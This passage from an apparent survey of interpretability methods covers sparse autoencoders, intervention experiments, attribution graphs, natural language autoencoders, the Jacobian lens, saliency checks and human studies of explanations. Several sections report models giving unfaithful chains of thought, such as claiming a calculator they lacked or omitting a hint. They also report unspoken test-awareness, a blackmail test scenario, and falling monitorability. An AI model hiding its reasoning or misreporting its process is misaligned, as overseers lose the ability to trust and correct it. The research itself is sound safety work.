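Unstable latents from different runs nevertheless covered much the same region of activation space. Two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. The region is then a property of the network, while the individual directions depend on the seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

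Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable autoencoders by pooling latents from several runs and initializing new autoencoders with the latents that recurred most often. The new autoencoders explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. But a recurring latent can still be misleading. Absorption occurs because training favors having few active latents, and this is true of every run, so changing the seed will not remove it.

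### Features on curves

Some concepts have no single correct set of directions. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and an autoencoder can rebuild any point on that circle from four directions spaced 90 degrees apart, with at most two active at once. Rotating all four by 20 degrees would work equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues, which argues that such concepts make differences between autoencoders trained with different random seeds predictable.

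An autoencoder might instead use a separate latent for each stretch of the curve. With only one active latent per input, it would need 32 directions to place every point on a circle within 10% of the radius. A researcher who described these latents one by one would get 32 narrow features and could easily miss the circle that connects them. Researchers can find such shapes by looking at how latents are arranged relative to one another, which a list of descriptions doesn't show.

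### Random networks as a control

A method for finding what a network has learned should give different results for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones of similar size and trained autoencoders on the activations of both versions.

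A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then judged whether the highlighted tokens in a text matched each description. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. The test did measure something, because scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual ones.

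The likely reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences. A random network still passes on some information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can turn that into a latent for one word. Such a latent is easy to describe even though the network had no training. One clear difference Heap and colleagues found was that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few.

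By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is better evidence of learning than a latent for the word "bridge". The landmark's English and Japanese names share almost no tokens, so nothing in a random network would make it represent them similarly.

An autoencoder that has hardly learned anything can also score well. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Researchers therefore need to compare a high score with the scores from two controls, one with a random network and one with a nearly random autoencoder.

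### Probes, prompts and the case for discovery

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, the obvious alternative is a linear probe, a readout fitted to labelled examples. None of the Gemma autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested matched such a probe at identifying a word's first letter. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison that included tasks with few or unreliable labels, where a ready-made list of concepts ought to help most. Autoencoders performed better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

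AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, also tested steering, or pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. Simple baselines beat autoencoders at both detection and steering, and the best way to steer the output was to write the request into the prompt. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built from latents, particularly when the requests differed from the training examples. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority, though DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

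Defenders reply that such comparisons test concepts somebody has already named. They value autoencoders for discovering concepts that researchers did not know to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for grammatical sentences that was more accurate than the official labels of the dataset they used. Simpler methods could also uncover bad labels, so even this case does not show that an autoencoder was necessary.

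Discovery also requires less of the method, because a researcher looking for ideas does not need a complete list of latents or the only correct one, and can test each promising latent separately. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model truly uses. In their results, each seed produced interpretable latents that others missed, which suggests training several autoencoders. A fair test of discovery would give two groups the same model, but only one group an autoencoder, and count the unexpected behaviours each group found and confirmed.

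### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers at first hoped to use sparse autoencoders for much more than discovering features. Paulo and Belrose quote Elhage and colleagues as aiming to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let a developer check that a model would never lie. This aim assumes that a network has a definite set of features and that an autoencoder can find them all. The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network's representations consist entirely of linear features.

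Lewis Smith, a critic of the hypothesis, argues that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks represent some features linearly, as Engels and colleagues report. Curved representations refute the strong version, that all features are linear, but the dependence on seeds and the persistent error do not, because a faulty autoencoder could produce both even if every feature in the network were linear. Chanin and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can fail in this way, since theirs got one of the planted features wrong even though all of them were linear.

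Better autoencoders could therefore fix some of these failures without making the strong hypothesis true. They also would not show whether the network uses the features they extract. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in a layer to an explanation of the network's computation. The texts that activate a latent are evidence only for a claim near the lower end, that the layer contains information related to those texts. Claims near the upper end require experiments that change the feature.

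When a latent for deception activates, that can be a good reason for a developer monitoring the model to read the conversation. An inactive latent is only weak evidence that the model isn't being deceptive, because a more specific latent may activate instead for that kind of deception, or the deception may be represented in the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

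## Intervention experiments on features and circuits

A feature that researchers can read from a network's activations may not affect the network's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a feature to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the activations contained a strong pattern for "soccer", and Claude answered "soccer". The pattern could have produced the answer or reflected a choice that another part of the network had already made. The researchers then replaced the pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby" and let the rest of the network run as usual. Claude answered "rugby", so the pattern did affect the answer.

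### Removing, replacing and amplifying

An intervention changes an internal value of a network and measures how the output changes. The earlier layer with two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. The feature "curve" has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "fur" has (−0.6, 0.8). A picture in which both have strength 10 gives the activations (2, 14). A researcher can change the curve feature in three ways:

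- Ablation removes it. Subtracting 10 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−6, 8).
- Patching gives it the strength it had on another input. If that strength was 4, the activations become (−2.8, 10.4).
- Steering amplifies it by adding more of its direction. Adding 5 × (0.8, 0.6) gives (6, 17).

The strength of "fur" stays at 10 each time only because the two directions are perpendicular. Researchers apply the same operations to single neurons, to whole layers and to attention heads, which are the separate units that make up a transformer's attention.

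Patching usually gives the most specific evidence, because the researcher can predict a particular new answer rather than just a worse one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

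To find out, the researchers ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, so its later layers must have taken the state from the altered features. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would still have produced "Austin", and general damage to the model could have produced almost anything.

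Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to activate the new features, rather than copying the exact strengths from the Oakland run as a strict patch would. They had to activate the features more strongly when the replacement was not an American state, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

### Backup parts and unnatural values

Ablation can miss a part that has a duplicate, as in the earlier example of two neurons that respond to the same feature, or a part whose backup takes over only after the removal. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. They found a few attention heads that copied "Mary" to the output. When they ablated all these heads at once, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank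 by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name.

An intervention can also create activations that never occur in ordinary use, and the network's response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Setting a neuron to zero is a drastic change if its activation always lies between 5 and 7. Using the neuron's average instead is often safer, but the average may never occur in ordinary use either. If a network represents the days of the week on a circle, the average of all seven days is the centre, which stands for no day. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength, although these features are never negative normally. Even the Sacramento experiment combined a text about Dallas with the internal features of California, which is an odd pairing.

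The size of an intervention also matters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. A half-strength patch could therefore have no visible effect while a slightly stronger one had the full effect.

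Researchers can guard against these errors by trying several strengths and comparing each push with an equally large push in a random direction. They can also put more trust in results, such as "Sacramento", that random damage is unlikely to produce.

### Attribution graphs

Before Lindsey and colleagues could replace Texas features with California ones, they had to find the features involved and guess how they were connected. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

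The method starts with a replacement model, in which features that are easier to interpret replace the original neurons. A second network, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to approximate the output of every layer of neurons. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises active features, so only a few are active on each token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 were active on an average token.

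A replacement model by itself only roughly approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues built several for a small 18-layer model and tested the largest on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely next token half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention (how much each token draws on earlier tokens) at its values in the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may not reach it by the same steps.

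Fixing the attention makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *a* is the strength of the source feature *s*, and *w* is the total weight of all direct paths from *s* to the target feature *t*. If a Dallas feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, it contributes 2 to that feature. The sum of all contributions determines whether the Texas feature becomes active. Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones. This typically removes nine tenths of the features from the graph and reduces the share of behaviour it explains by 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

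In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained some shortcut reasoning. Ablation in the original model largely confirmed the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the capital group almost unchanged and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the capital group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

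Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own impression, with no fixed standard for "satisfying". The published examples come from the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anyone hoping to explain an arbitrary output would probably find the method disappointing on most prompts.

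Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by ablating features in the original model and ranking the effects on other features. This ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking of influences in the graph. When they made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences built up over further layers, so a single link in a graph can be trusted more than a long chain of links.

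Holding attention fixed leaves another gap, because the graph cannot show why a token drew on one earlier word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem with a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. The model began to comply, then refused at the start of a new sentence. The researchers set features for new sentences to zero. The model mostly refused straight away when attention was fixed, but continued to comply when attention could change too. The graph left out the changes in attention that caused this difference.

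### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complicated outputs that researchers still have to interpret. A natural language autoencoder instead describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

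It uses two language models, both built from the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in the place where a token's numbers would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's result. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a good reconstruction.

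This formula doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the reconstructions improved while the text degenerated into nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60 to 80%. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

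Researchers tested a text description of an activation in Claude Opus 4.6 by editing it. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the next line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

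Patching in the activation rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6 at all. The same patch worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the plan for the rhyme. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

Steering with an edited description that contains "mouse" might also simply promote the word "mouse", whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. This made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did, although the edit did not name any number to output. The result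 is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions also contain many false claims, such as that a text about Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Researchers can measure this rate only for claims about the input text. They can't check a claim that the model suspects a trick, for example, because they have no record of its suspicions.

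Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing how much a prompt resembled a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any sampled token referred to being tested. In 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, more than 5% of responses showed awareness of a test by this measure. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Of 50 ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged two, both about designing tests. More realistic wording tended to lower the rate. But in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly, and even descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention it. A description that does not mention a suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

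The verbalizer is also a large network that nobody can fully interpret. Its description might include a plausible inference that the activation does not contain, and no one can trace a sentence in the description back to a part of the activation. A linear probe is much less able to add information that the activation lacks.

Cost also limits the method. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about $1,150 at $2 an hour per GPU. Using the trained system can be more demanding, because describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating about 5 million tokens. Anthropic has used the method on selected passages when checking models before release.

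### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also turns activations into words, but without a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses it as its main tool to look for concepts that a model is ready to express, whether or not the model is about to express them.

For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activation would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

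$$J = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_t}, \qquad t' \ge t$$

*J* is a table of numbers, known in calculus as a Jacobian, that estimates how any activation in a given layer will tend to affect the end of the network. It is averaged across texts because a change can promote a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Multiplying an activation by *J*, and then by the table the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out *J* and treats every layer as if it were the last. It works well near the end of the network but is less reliable in earlier layers.

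Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens's list includes "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers exchanged the strengths of "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". For example, if "spider" has direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 5, "ant" has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 1, and the rest of the activation is (0, 0, 7), the total is (5.6, 0.8, 7). Exchanging the two strengths changes the total to (4, 4, 7) and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

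On 50 prompts that required a similar unspoken step, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the network used the animal to calculate the answer. If swapping the animals had worked because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

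The researchers also tested whether the same edit would change the answers to different questions. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to the ones for China. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and number swaps did badly. The model may handle small numbers in a way that the lens doesn't detect, or its internal representation of a number may not match the direction for the written word.

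An experiment with a Spanish passage showed that a word can appear in the lens even when the model does not depend on it for the task. The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected the foreign sentence.

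The words in the lens account for at most 10% of the variance in activations in the layers the researchers examined, but this small part seems to matter a great deal for multi-step answers. In a test on 90 prompts, the researchers found the direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The first part carried 10 to 15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the first part. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore passed through the first part.

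The lens has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. The list also does not show how concepts relate, so one containing "spider", "ant" and "bigger" would not show which animal is bigger. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the network, and the researchers do not know whether those layers contain no such concepts or the method fails there. They also cannot predict which tasks will depend on what the lens finds.

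### The written chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is another possible explanation of the answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. It may still be unfaithful, because a model can reach its answer by a different process from the one it writes down.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation in three cases. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its attribution graph showed it using the square root of 64, as it had written. In another problem it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In the third case, the user suggested a final answer to a problem involving the same cosine, and the model worked backwards from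 that answer to a value for the cosine that would produce it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. A similar change in the square-root problem did not affect the result.

Changing a suggestion in the prompt is also an intervention, and it doesn't require access to a model's activations. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* to measure how often models mention what influenced them. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

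Despite these percentages, much written reasoning may still affect the answer. A model can follow a hint to a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so its written reasoning can omit the hint. It can omit less when it needs to write down intermediate results to solve the problem. An experiment with the Jacobian lens supports this. Ablating the ten strongest concepts at each token harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The written steps apparently replaced some of the intermediate results it would otherwise have held in its activations.

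Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works, and OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. For example, one that leaves out a professor's hint might still contain a plan to cheat on a task. A faithful account of a calculation, meanwhile, may be too long or too compressed for a person or program to check.

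## Experiments on whether explanations help people

An explanation can describe a network correctly and still not help anyone make a better decision, so researchers test accuracy and usefulness separately. They check whether an explanation reflects what the network learned by changing the network and seeing whether the explanation changes too. To find out whether the explanation helps, they show it to some people and not to others and compare their decisions.

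Many of these experiments use heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour a picture to mark the pixels that influenced the network's output.

### Heat maps and random weights

The simplest heat map shows how steeply the network's score for an answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Guided backpropagation also calculates these slopes, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers. Grad-CAM calculates slopes for a late layer instead of the pixels, so it marks broad regions.

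*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. The simple slope maps and the Grad-CAM maps did change, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

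In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer.

Some methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness, and its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had random weights. This is because a pixel with brightness 0 stays blank whatever its slope. Suppose two pixels in a digit have brightness 1 and a background pixel has brightness 0. Slopes of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.5 give a map of (0.7, −0.2, 0), and random slopes of −0.4, 0.9 and −0.6 give (−0.4, 0.9, 0). The signs change, but both maps mark the digit and leave the background blank, so someone judging by eye could take either for a sensible explanation. *Is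 Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When a picture contains a single object, a correct map can look like an outline of that object, so the original test may have been too harsh on some methods.

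Researchers still use the original test, which randomizes a model's weights to see whether its heat maps change. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heat maps changed considerably. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map can still mislead. For example, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods whose maps depend on the weights.

### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

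Heat maps and similar tools have exposed serious faults in medical neural networks. In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to examine such networks and found that the networks relied on features unrelated to the disease. They appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists some of these features: the markers that label the left or right side of the body, other annotations, and the borders of the image.

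Suppose all the X-rays of COVID-19 patients come from a hospital that puts its marker in the top left corner, and all the others come from a hospital that puts it in the top right. A network could classify every picture correctly by looking at the corners, which researchers call shortcut learning. Training would not discourage this, because the shortcut gives the right answer every time. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on data from elsewhere is not enough to rule out shortcuts. The network would also pass a test on X-rays from a third hospital if that hospital put the marker in the top left for COVID-19 patients and in the top right for everyone else.

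The explanations helped here because the faults were easy to recognise. A letter in the corner of an X-ray cannot be a symptom, and anyone can see that it lies outside the lungs. For further evidence, the researchers could compare results between hospitals, and *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that they used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. A heat map would be less useful for finding a shortcut with no particular location, such as the overall contrast of the image.

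### Clinicians with a biased model

DeGrave and colleagues were looking for faults, whereas a doctor usually looks at an explanation while trying to diagnose a patient. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps would protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

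Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with the predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six patients, and a deliberately biased one made them for the other three. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The other accuracies in the table are the sum of that baseline and the reported changes.

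| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). So they may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse, but they are very unlikely to have prevented all of it.

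One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. To benefit from the heat maps, a clinician had to notice that the model was responding to bone, realise that this was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, and then reach a better diagnosis without the model. This is much harder than dismissing a heat map that highlights a marker in the corner of an X-ray.

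Heat maps may also add little when a model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7% of those it assessed) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice or a longer look could also have contributed, since the neurosurgeons went through the conditions in sequence.

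Explanations can seem more helpful than they are when all the advice in an experiment is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. Anything that persuades people to follow correct advice will improve their accuracy, even if it would persuade them just as well to follow wrong advice.

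### Reliance on wrong advice

Accepting an AI's wrong answer is called over-reliance. An explanation should reduce it by giving people a chance to spot the mistake. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier experiments were badly suited to testing this, because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, the AI's help raised people's accuracy from 51.1% to 74.6%, but the AI alone was 87.0% accurate, so people would have done better by copying its every answer.

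Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that supported the answer.

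On the beer reviews, unaided participants were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. Participants who saw the AI's answers and confidence reached 89%, higher than either alone. Adding explanations in the form of highlighted words gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other tasks either. Explanations tended to make participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

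Explanations written by a person did no better on the reviews, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made participants less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw such obvious errors learned to rely on the AI less.

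A later set of experiments found conditions in which explanations do reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer can take as much effort as reading the passage, so people may accept the answer unchecked. When the explanation is a route drawn through a large maze, following it takes much less effort than finding a route unaided.

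They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money.

Explanations of maze solutions are easy to check, because anyone can see whether a route crosses a wall. A heat map gives a clinician no comparable way to check a diagnosis. It can show that the model used the lower left lung, but the clinician still has to decide whether that part of the lung shows pneumonia, which is most of the original task. If the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues is right, heat maps should therefore help little in a study like Jabbour and colleagues', though neither group tested that directly.

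Designers can also force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. In a study cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct advice more often, which limited the overall benefit.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The explanations so far have concerned things people already understood, such as lungs, reviews and mazes. A network that outperforms every person may have learned concepts that nobody has described. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, is a good place to look for them because chess players have written down their ideas for centuries.

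In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that represent plans. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it ranked highest and some that it ranked lower. They then looked for a direction that used as few neurons as possible and along which the top-ranked continuation scored higher than the others at every step.

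Most of the directions they found failed one of two further tests. The first tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero played better after training on positions that illustrated the concept, and it eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested whether the direction was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from those on human games, and it eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

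Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without a description of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

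| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The 15 in the last row is probably a misprint for 16, because the preprint gives that player's final score as 44%. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers to 24.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which it would soon have to retreat. This provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, as most players would. On the new puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

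Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They describe no control group, such as grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations. They assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second set is less likely to have been systematically easier. But the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with top grandmasters, who look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated concepts would help settle the question.

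The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (the likely size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation and scores change only by whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, instead of seven times. That is still some evidence of learning, but it comes from only four people.

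Even a successful replication would not show that the grandmasters understood AlphaZero. They would have learned to choose some of its moves, but perhaps for different reasons. That may be enough for a chess player, since a better move helps win games whatever the reason behind it, but a doctor who has to justify a treatment to a patient also needs to understand the reasons for it.

### Models that need no separate explanation

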